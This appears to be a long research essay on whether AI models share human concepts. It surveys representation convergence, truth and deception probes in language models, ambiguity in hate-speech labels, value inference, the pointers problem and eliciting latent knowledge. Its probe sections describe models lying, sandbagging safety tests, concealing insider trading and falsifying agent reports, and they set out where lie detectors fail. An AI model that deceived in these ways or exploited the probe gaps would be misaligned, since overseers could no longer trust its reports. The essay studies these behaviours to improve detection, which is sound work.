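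Their more surprising test compared vision models with language models, using a set of captioned Wikipedia images. They gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented as most similar, then did the same for its caption in the language model. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16, which means that two lists of ten shared between one and two neighbours on average. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete.

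Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. A network that has to perform more tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved that certain idealised learners converge on the same similarities. These learners represent two things as similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance:

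similarity = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))]

If dogs appear in 10% of scenes, dog leads in 5% and both in 4%, their pointwise mutual information is log(0.04/(0.10 × 0.05)) = log 8, or about 2.1. A learner that read a complete list of what was in each scene would get the same number as one that saw the scenes.

Captions usually leave out details such as a banana being yellow, so these details appear less often in text than in photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires each kind of data to preserve all the information about an event. Consistent with this, they found that language and vision models agreed more when the captions were more detailed.

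### Neighbours or distances?

Later studies disagree about what the networks share. Suppose one model places a dog, a wolf and a trout at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 30. Each animal has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the trout is ten times as far from the dog in the second. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks converge only on which items are neighbours.

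Gröger and colleagues found that larger models can score higher on measures of similarity by chance. Some measures give two unrelated representations a higher score when the representations have more entries. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more layers to try. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between pictures and captions, recalculated the best score many times, and counted only the part of the real score above a threshold set by the shuffled scores. They did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models.

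Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that compares all the similarities at once, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once, because CKA both covers the whole space and depends on distances. They instead compared minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Better models also shared more of these links, even after the correction. When the researchers required the lengths of the links to match as well, the trend weakened, as it did for neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which things are related across the whole space, but much less on how far apart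 those things are.

The evidence for that conclusion may be weaker than it seems. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In their vision and language models, these links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared, so the test of global structure mostly repeated the local one. They also found that correcting a score taken from the best of all layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend in CKA from upward (0.68) to downward (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers, the corrected CKA kept its original direction. Shi and colleagues therefore regard convergence on global structure as an open question.

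For a fixed number of neighbours, a larger test set makes the neighbour score require a finer match. The ten nearest neighbours of a terrier photograph among 1,000 pictures are the closest 1%, which might include any dog. Among 100,000 pictures, they are the closest 0.01%, which might all be terriers on sofas. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap collapses on larger sets unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion, and concluded that the shared structure is coarse. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to this change of scale, and found that the overlap stayed nearly stable when the neighbours were a fixed share of the set. On either account, a high score for broad neighbourhoods is weak evidence that two models agree on finer ones.

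Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that networks record the same attributes for each object but give those attributes different weights. This would explain why objects' nearest neighbours match better across networks than the distances between objects do. In support, they found that representations rewritten by sparse autoencoders often matched better across models than the originals did. The difference in weights would also explain why reweighting alone made several vision models group things more as people do.

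### Converging on what?

These neighbour scores don't use human judgements. Two vision models that both grouped cages with animals, as VGG-16 did, would agree with each other but not with people. Several vision models share a bias towards colour and texture, so agreement between networks can reflect a common error. The best direct evidence that models and people converge concerns simple perceptual qualities. Huh and colleagues roughly reproduced the layout of colours that people perceive, both from which colours occur together in images and from which colour words occur together in text.

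Shared training data could also explain much of the agreement. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and they may use human categories because people wrote that text. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones. The pattern suggested that noise in a word's representation falls with the square root of the word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the noise. Two learners in the same world would also agree more about things they meet often, so we can't tell from this result whether the models found their concepts in the world or copied them from people.

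The match between models trained only on images and models trained only on text is harder to attribute to copying, since the two have no training examples in common. But people chose what to photograph as well as what to write, so both kinds of data may reflect human concepts. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often design AI systems to imitate human reasoning, which could make the systems converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. If models inherit their concepts from human data, we should expect less agreement from a system that learns mostly from simulations or its own trial and error.

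Concepts tied to human needs raise a different problem. A dandelion in a lawn and one in a salad bed can be identical plants, but a gardener may call only the one in the lawn a weed. Weeds share few physical features, so under Saxe and colleagues' theory, a network that learned only about plants would be unlikely to group them. Huh and colleagues give the more abstract example of a belief in freedom of speech, which is easy to write down but hard to show in a picture.

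A learner that also has to predict what gardeners pull up has a reason to represent weeds. The concept could then be a natural abstraction of a world that includes gardeners, though not of plants alone. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, makes a similar distinction for values. It describes a specific conception of value, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, as unlikely to be a natural abstraction, but some parts of human values, and some of the things they depend on, as plausible ones.

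Disagreement between people further limits how much we can expect different learners to reach the same concepts. Suppose two gardeners both pull up thistles, but only one pulls up clover. A learner can watch either gardener and learn that thistles are weeds, so that part of the concept is redundant in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. But watching one gardener doesn't reveal how the other treats clover. The theorem therefore gives us reason to expect different learners to agree about thistles, but not about clover.

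## Do language models represent truth, deception and harm as people mean them?

Developers want models to be truthful, to avoid deceiving people and to do no harm. The cases these words cover share few surface features, and cases they don't cover can look almost the same. "Paris is in France" differs from "Paris is in Poland" by one word, and a lie can use the same words as an honest mistake. Language models nonetheless represent something close to truth, at least for simple factual statements. The evidence on deception is weaker, because many probes for deception instead detect something that accompanied it in their training data. Harm is even harder to study, because people disagree about what counts as harm in many cases.

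### One truth direction or two?

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, and fitted linear probes to separate the true from the false. In the two larger models, probes fitted only on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words correctly, even though the two kinds of statement have little in common except that both can be true or false.

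The models also used such directions. Marks and Tegmark asked the 13-billion-parameter model to label statements as true or false while they shifted its representations of those statements along a probe's direction. With the best direction, shifting false statements moved the model's answers 85% of the way to its usual answers on true ones. Shifting true statements the other way moved its answers 97% of the way to "false". This meets both of Freiesleben's conditions for representing a concept.

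Earlier that year, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) had shown that a truth probe can easily learn something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks to read truth from the representations of LLaMA 30B. In the model's last layer, these probes correctly classified 82.6% of statements about science but only 40.8% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", where guessing would get about 50%. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score on negated science statements only to 52.6%.

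Negation is easy to test, but Levinstein and Herrmann also list properties that are much harder to separate from truth, such as "true and easy to verify" or "true and commonly believed". Researchers can label only statements whose truth they know, and most of those are also verifiable and widely believed. Marks and Tegmark accept that the direction they found might represent "commonly believed" instead of truth. The distinction would matter most if a model correctly represented something that most people get wrong.

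The experiments did rule out one alternative, that the direction tracks how likely a piece of text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the sentence false. Probes fitted to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on datasets of this kind.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained the failure on negation with two directions. In a simplified version, the representation of a statement is:

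*h* = *t*·*g* + *t*·*p*·*q*

Here *t* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction *g* marks truth in general, and *q* marks truth in a way that reverses under negation. Suppose *g* and *q* are at right angles. A probe fitted only on ordinary statements learns the direction *w* = *g* + *q*, which gives:

ordinary statements: *w*·*h* = *t*(|*g*|² + |*q*|²)

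negated statements: *w*·*h* = *t*(|*g*|² − |*q*|²)

If *q* is longer than *g*, the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Fitting on both affirmative and negated statements lets a researcher separate *g* from *q*. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, a classifier built this way labeled 94% of simple statements correctly. In scenarios where the model itself wrote the lie, it distinguished lies from honest replies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

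The second direction, *q*, may only reflect which layer the researchers examined. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, *q* accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and *g* for about 10%. With these values, the formula gives negated statements the wrong sign (0.10 − 0.38 = −0.28), and probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked false negated statements above true ones almost every time. The two directions were about equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed. In the middle layers *g* was the stronger direction, and a probe fitted on statements without negation also worked well on negated ones.

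### How far a truth direction reaches

Most of these studies report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe always scores the false statement higher.

Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions worked well for recalled facts but poorly for statements that require counting. One such statement is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe fitted on these five-city statements reached an AUROC of 0.82 on them, but one fitted on two-city statements reached only 0.57. Probes fitted on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three. The researchers didn't check whether the models, which had at most 9 billion parameters, could answer these questions, so some of the probes' failures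 may have happened because the models couldn't.

In a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, truth directions generalised more widely. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ordinary moral judgements. Probes fitted on any one of these types transferred well to the others, but poorly to two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

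One was sycophantic lying. The model first answered a science question, then got the same question from a user who claimed expertise and suggested a different answer. Ying and colleagues counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. But people who defer to an expert have sometimes changed their minds, and a truth probe should not flag an answer the model now represents as true.

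In the other test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Since the user expected falsehoods, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies. A probe that followed literal truth would have scored near 0, and one that followed the user's expectations would have scored near 1. The actual score suggests that the probes followed neither consistently.

A probe fitted on all the types together did well on every one of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction. But such a probe could succeed without one. Suppose three types of statement have separate truth directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so that a statement of type *k* has the representation *h* = *t*·*d*ₖ. A joint probe can use the sum of the three:

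*w* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃, so *w*·*h* = *t*

The probe classifies all three types of deception perfectly, although they share no direction. On a fourth type with its own direction, *w*·*h* is 0, so the probe does no better than chance. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility and warn that even broadly trained probes may miss new kinds of deception.

Their steering experiment supports the same conclusion. In Llama 3.1 8B, shifting the model along most of the directions specific to one type made it favour correct answers slightly more, while shifting it along the general direction made it favour them slightly less. The general direction may therefore be useful for detecting truth even though the model doesn't use it to produce true answers. However, the test covered only factual questions, which suit some of the specific directions better.

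The angle between two probes is weaker evidence for separate truth directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. But an ordinary angle also counts parts of the space where the data barely vary. Suppose one probe has weights (1, 3) and another (1, −3), and the variance of the data is 1 along the first entry but only 0.01 along the second. The cosine between the probes is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem almost opposed. Weighting each entry by its variance gives:

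(1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) ≈ 0.83

The two probes therefore produce similar outputs on these data. Ying and colleagues found that this weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Direct tests of transfer are more informative, and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* also found failures in such tests. Probes for general-knowledge questions transferred to one another, but probes for specialised subjects did not.

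Models could acquire a truth direction from predicting text alone. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. Distinguishing true from false helped the model predict what came next. A direction learned this way would track which claims tend to appear alongside true ones, so it could miss an error that reliable sources repeat.

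### False statements, lies and deception

A statement can be false whatever its speaker thinks. Lying, on a common definition, means stating something one believes to be false, and deceiving someone usually means trying to give them a false belief. These come apart in ordinary cases:

| Case | False statement? | Contrary belief? | Meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reports that a test passed, knowing it failed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
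| A model repeats an outdated fact that it accepts | Yes | No | No |
| A model plays a flat-earther at the user's request | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent reports the 40 tests that passed and hides the three that failed | No | No | Yes |

Most people would call the false test report and the hidden failures deceptive, but not the outdated fact or the role-play. A perfect detector of false statements would flag the outdated fact and the role-play, and would miss the hidden failures. A perfect detector of statements the model disbelieves would do the same, except that it wouldn't flag the outdated fact.

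*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some of the three open models it tested could reliably mislead people with statements that aren't false. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog notes that lie detectors score only assertions, so a model can conceal a great deal without triggering one. A model can also say something false without being dishonest, if the error is sincere. Scale AI argues that many honesty tests actually measure accuracy, and it built a benchmark to separate the two. On that benchmark, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

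Probes for different kinds of deception may also need different training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) generated training prompts for 16 kinds, including white lies, bluffs, evasion, concealment and partial truths. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), which examined fabrication and omission, cites earlier evidence that models can represent some kinds of deception differently, while their representations of other kinds overlap heavily. The word "deceptive" could therefore correspond to several distinctions inside a model, much as one human label can correspond to several latents.

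### How much deception do probes catch?

The best-known results come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fitted one probe on Llama 3.3 70B's representations under contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest, and another on simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested whether such probes could detect the model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety tests. Their summary post, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. They still consider this insufficient as a robust defence. The 1% false-positive rate was measured on chats unrelated to deception, so it doesn't show how often the probe would flag fiction, negotiation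 or honest discussion of lying.

Results were much worse for AI agents carrying out tasks. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification that had an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it detected only 18.9%. With 100,000 neutral turns a day, the stricter threshold would reduce false alarms from about 2,000 to 1,000, but the probe would miss two-thirds of the runs it had detected before. When the target also included concealment and equivocation, detection at the 2% threshold fell to 35.9%.

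A probe can have a high AUROC and such low detection rates because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would raise far too many alarms. *AgentDecept* also applied the probe to GLM-4.7-Flash's representations while that model processed transcripts of Gemini's runs. A probe used this way can detect that the text looks like falsification, but it has no access to what Gemini represented as true.

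How well lie detectors work also depends on how a model came to lie. *Did You Lie?* (2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Two detectors used the models' representations, one used the probabilities of their answers, and one used their written reasoning. When the models were prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. The researchers also trained 13 models to lie, and every detector except the one that used written reasoning did much worse on these.

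### What the probes follow instead

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used role-play to find out what earlier probes had learned. They collected 8,916 responses from three models that answered factual questions either as a normal assistant or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt.

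They also built a test in which the true reply breaks an instruction and the false reply follows it. For example, the model must add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the two replies are "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a higher score means that the probe more often rated the true reply as more truthful.

| What the probe was fitted on | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth against instructions |
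|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

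All five earlier probes in the table usually rated "[11]" as more truthful than "(13)". They seem to have partly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. Developers train models to be honest, so in most examples a lie also breaks an instruction, and the labels don't show which of the two the probe should detect. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe, in the last row, on data that included cases in which the model had to lie to comply, so it couldn't rely on compliance to identify honest answers. Its perfect score on the last test is therefore unsurprising, but it also did best on the characters. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the last test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

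*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) demonstrates a related confusion. If a model answers honestly throughout a probe's training data, its answer always matches the true one, so a probe meant to detect "the true answer is yes" may instead detect "the model will answer yes". When the model starts to lie, that probe is wrong every time and its AUROC falls to about 0, which can look as if the model has stopped representing the truth. In the experiment, probes fitted only on honest answers scored near 0 on lies in the final layer, but probes fitted on a mixture of honest and deceptive answers scored 1.000, so the model still represented the truth. This held even for a model that had learned to lie because training rewarded it.

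Some probes for deception generalise much better. *Rift* (2026) described each model's representations by their similarity to 48 shared reference points, so that one model's probe could be applied to another. A probe fitted on Qwen detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2. Probes also transferred between languages, and between role-played lies and a game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. This is good evidence that instructed lies share a direction. But the models were instructed to deceive in both the role-play and the game, so the transfer between them is little evidence about omission or about lies that a model learned in training.

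### Who decides what counts as a lie?

To fit or test a probe, researchers must label some responses as deceptive, which usually requires a view about what the model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers from the ordinary assistant and used only questions that it answered correctly. They call these answers its default beliefs and count any contradiction as a lie, even in role-play, because users see the same false content either way. This rule is reasonable for catching misinformation, but people don't ordinarily call an actor's lines lies. A probe that ignored harmless role-play would therefore match the everyday concept better but score worse under this rule.

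AISI's researchers required more evidence of belief, checking that each of their 13 models stated the hidden belief in its written reasoning and applied it to new tasks. Many models that earlier studies had trained to lie failed this requirement, so both the successes and the failures of probes on them are hard to interpret. For example, if a model has come to believe the falsehood it was trained to repeat, a lie detector is correct not to flag it.

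Neither approach shows that a model intends to mislead. The Anthropic post cites Smith and colleagues, who argue that strategic deception is fundamentally difficult to distinguish from a reflexive response. An overseer who wants to catch deception therefore has to decide separately what to do about fiction, deference to the user and selective reporting, because a probe fitted on simple lies won't settle those cases in a principled way.

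### Is hate speech blurred in the model or among people?

People disagree much more about what counts as hate speech than about whether Paris is in France, so a model that fails to separate hate speech from other speech might be reflecting real uncertainty. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) measured how well GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and BERT-large separate three pairs of topics. For each pair, they took 100 sentences on each topic and divided the average distance between sentences on different topics by the average distance between sentences on the same topic. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

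| Pair | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hate speech and other speech | 1.012 | 1.012 |

The researchers conclude that the models separate concepts less as the concepts become more ambiguous. But BERT separated the two branches of computer science slightly more than it separated computer science from Shakespeare, so only the drop for hate speech is clear. The researchers also compared how the sentences on each side of a pair were spread out. The difference in spread was about a third as large for hate speech as for the other pairs, and in BERT it was no larger than chance could explain. Asking the models to classify each text as hate speech or not did not restore the separation.

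The pairs differ in topic as well as ambiguity. The academic pairs cover different subjects, while all the tweets came from one corpus about the 2020 US election. Using one corpus prevents a difference in topic from being mistaken for a difference in hatefulness, but it also means the tweets lack the difference in topic that separates Shakespeare from algorithms. True and false statements about cities also share a topic, so their ratio would probably be near 1 even though nobody disputes the labels. A fairer comparison would include an undisputed distinction within the tweets, such as whether the writer has already voted.

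A ratio near 1 doesn't mean that the model lacks the distinction either. Suppose a representation has 2,880 entries, as in GPT-OSS-20B, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The two classes differ only along one direction, where their averages are 4 apart. The average squared distance is 2 × 2,880 = 5,760 within a class and 5,760 + 4² = 5,776 between classes, so the ratio of distances is about:

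√(5,776/5,760) ≈ 1.001

Yet a linear probe along that one direction would classify about 98% of cases correctly. Real representations vary mainly along far fewer directions, but even with 100 entries the ratio would be only 1.04. Ponde and colleagues' result shows that hatefulness isn't a prominent feature of these representations, much as the odd-one-out task showed for "animal" in many vision models. They acknowledge that the result doesn't rule out classification.

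The labels are also imprecise. Ponde and colleagues derived them from a corpus that annotated hateful and offensive speech together, and one of their three sample tweets for hate speech is "Worship of dictator trump." Many people would call that rude or partisan, but not hate speech. A model that represented such tweets as similar to other political insults might be closer to the everyday concept of hate speech than the label is.

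Annotators disagree most about whether speech is hateful or merely offensive. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a collection of posts that several people had labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The choice between hateful and offensive accounted for 42.6% of all disagreement. Models were more than 22 percentage points less accurate on disputed posts than on posts where annotators agreed.

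Part of that drop would appear even if a model shared the human concept. If a typical person agrees with the consensus on 95% of undisputed posts, their agreement falls by 28 points on posts that split people two to one, because they side with the majority on only about 67% of those. But models trained on majority labels were more overconfident in their errors on boundary cases than models trained to predict each annotator's answer. This overconfidence is a flaw in the models, and majority labels encourage it because they record a two-to-one split as if it were unanimous.

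Detailed instructions don't always get annotators to agree. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) notes that agreement on German hate speech was low even under detailed guidelines, and that labelling is harder when annotators have to distinguish hostility towards a group from criticism of a policy. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which studies slurs that the communities they target have reclaimed, argues that disagreement reflects people's social position, not just noise.

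Comparing posts that people agree on with posts they dispute would help to show where the blur comes from. If a model separates the agreed posts sharply and places the disputed ones in between, its representation matches a human concept with a clear core and a vague edge. If it also mixes up the agreed posts, the problem lies in the model or the measurement. The HateXplain results suggest a clearer core, but they come from classifiers trained for the task. Ponde and colleagues averaged over all the posts, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

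A concept's boundary may also seem vague because different people draw it in different but precise places. Suppose half of a community considers every use of a certain slur hateful, and the other half makes an exception for uses by community members. Each half could label posts with perfect consistency, yet the combined labels would split evenly on every use by a member. A model could represent both boundaries accurately and still score poorly against the combined labels.

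## How does a difference in concepts become a difference in goals?

A child and an adult can both want to share juice equally and still disagree about how to pour it. Rane and colleagues note that young children think a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. A child who thinks this way might try to be fair by filling both glasses to the same height. An adult who assumed the child understood volume would conclude that the child wanted the person with the wide glass to get more. An AI system that infers what people want from what they do can make the same kind of mistake.

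### Inferring values from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner observes someone's actions and infers which rewards would explain them. The learner has a transition function *T*, which gives the probability of each outcome of each action, and considers various reward functions *R*, which say how much the person values each outcome. After observing a path ζ, it computes:

P(*R* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*, *T*) × P(*R*)

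P(*R*) is how plausible the rewards were beforehand. P(ζ | *R*, *T*) is how likely someone who wanted *R* and planned fairly well would be to take path ζ. The standard method assumes this person plans with the true *T*.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, drop this assumption. They suppose that the person plans with a simplified picture of the situation, called a construal, which has its own transition function *T̃*. The learner then infers the person's construal and rewards together:

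P(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) × P(*R*, *T̃*)

This covers only concepts about what a person thinks they can do with a thing, but those are enough to cause a serious error about values.

### The unrecognised gate

Suppose someone can walk to work in 4 minutes through a gate in a garden wall, or in 10 minutes by going around the garden. The gate is the same green as the wall, so they mistake it for part of the wall and go around. A learner that observes this has to infer whether they dislike the garden.

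Say that 10% of people dislike it. Among people who recognise the gate, those who dislike the garden go round 95% of the time and everyone else goes round 5% of the time. A learner that assumes the walker recognises the gate gets:

P(dislike | went round) = (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

After three such walks, the probability is 99.9%.

Now suppose the learner allows a 20% chance that the walker doesn't recognise the gate, in which case they always go round. There are four possibilities:

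| Dislikes the garden? | Recognises the gate? | Prior | Chance of going round | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.076 |
| No | No | 0.18 | 1 | 0.180 |
| Yes | No | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 |

The products add up to 0.312, and the two rows with a dislike account for 0.096 of that, so the probability of a dislike is about 31%. Two more walks raise it only to 33%, because someone who misses the gate and someone who dislikes the garden behave almost identically.

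Then a gardener props the gate open, so anyone would recognise it, and the walker goes through. The joint learner's probability of a dislike falls to about 3%, while the first learner's is still 98% because three walks round the wall outweigh one through the gate. A navigation app built on the first learner would keep sending this person the long way.

The joint learner's answer depends heavily on its starting assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that observing behaviour can't remove this dependence, because any reward function fits any behaviour under some assumption about how the person plans. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Someone who wants to arrive quickly and plans well behaves exactly like someone who wants to arrive slowly and always picks the worst plan, and the two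 descriptions are about equally simple. The open gate was informative only because we assumed that everyone would recognise it and that people usually act on their preferences.

### How large is the error in practice?

Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on how much ignoring construals can change the value of what the learner goes on to do:

gap ≤ [γ*R*ₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)²] × *D*

Here γ sets how much future rewards count, *R*ₘₐₓ is the largest reward, and *D* is the largest difference between *T* and *T̃* for any single action. With γ = 0.9 and *R*ₘₐₓ = 1, the limit is 90*D*. If the person thinks a gate opens 99% of the time and it always opens, *D* is 0.02 and the gap is at most 1.8. If they think the gate is solid wall, *D* is 2 and the limit is 180. But total rewards in this setting must be between −10 and 10, so no two plans can differ by more than 20, and a limit of 180 adds no information.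 The formula is therefore somewhat reassuring when concepts differ slightly, but not when someone has missed a passage entirely.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) construct small errors in a model of human behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the rewards grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

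Rane and colleagues tested whether large errors occur by simulating people walking through three mazes towards a pink or a yellow goal. The mazes contained solid-looking blocks with notches that people could walk through. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but didn't understand notches, and could reach pink without using a notch in only one maze. The walker therefore went to yellow twice and pink once. The standard learner confidently concluded that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint learner correctly inferred a preference for pink. When the walker understood notches, the two learners did equally well.

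The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. In the hardest case 70% answered correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint learner's and 0.76 with the standard learner's, but each correlation is based on only four cases. The instructions told participants that walkers might overlook the notches, so the experiment shows that most people can allow for a missing concept when told about it, but it doesn't show that they do so unprompted.

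There is better evidence that people plan with simplified pictures. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) had 161 people find their way through mazes and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People were generally more aware of the obstacles that mattered for planning a good route. These simplifications can persist after they stop being useful. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Mark Ho describes mazes in which notches were useless at first and later became shortcuts. People who had learned to ignore the notches tended to keep ignoring them.

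A learner can sometimes tell that its assumptions about a person are wrong. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tended not to notice ice, then tried to explain the driver's routes by assuming the driver noticed the ice and liked driving on it. Even the best-fitting simulated driver of this second kind was noisier than the original and largely avoided one of two ice patches that the original had crossed about equally often. A learner would get no such warning in the gate example, because a dislike of the garden explains the walks almost perfectly.

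### The pointers problem

The learner and the walker both represent the place where the gate is, but *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) considers what happens when a person's values concern something that has no counterpart in the learner's model.

People care more about things they infer, such as whether a stranger is happy, than about what they directly see. They also care about how these things really are, so someone with a missing friend wants the friend to be alive, not just to believe it. In Wentworth's terms, a person's values are a function of hidden variables in their own model of the world. The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, those variables correspond to in the world or in another model.

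Sometimes the concepts people use to state goals correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI system that used this person's model of the world would make bad predictions, because the model contains ghosts. If it used a better model, it would have nothing to apply the person's wish to.

Even when a goal refers to something real, a system can learn to satisfy the person's estimate of it instead. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but can't object to killings that no picture shows. The system could then learn that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

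Observing the person's choices for longer wouldn't necessarily fix this. People choose based on what they believe, so their choices don't show how they would want the system to act where those beliefs are wrong. Their choices also don't show how much they value the happiness of people those choices never affect.

### A reporter that answers as a person would

If a system already has the relevant information, we might ask it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines why this could fail. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after any series of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Replacing the diamond with a convincing fake would also look good on video, so the developers train another part, the reporter, to use the predictor's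 internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

The developers want a reporter that translates the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, for example, the reporter should check the points inside the room for a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter a direct translator. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

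Suppose people label 1,000 videos. If they get every label right, both reporters score 1,000 and training doesn't favor the translator. If a trick fools them in ten videos, the translator scores 990 and the simulator still scores 1,000. When the system later finds a plan that would fool everyone, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. A truth probe that has learned "commonly believed" instead of "true" would fail in the same way.

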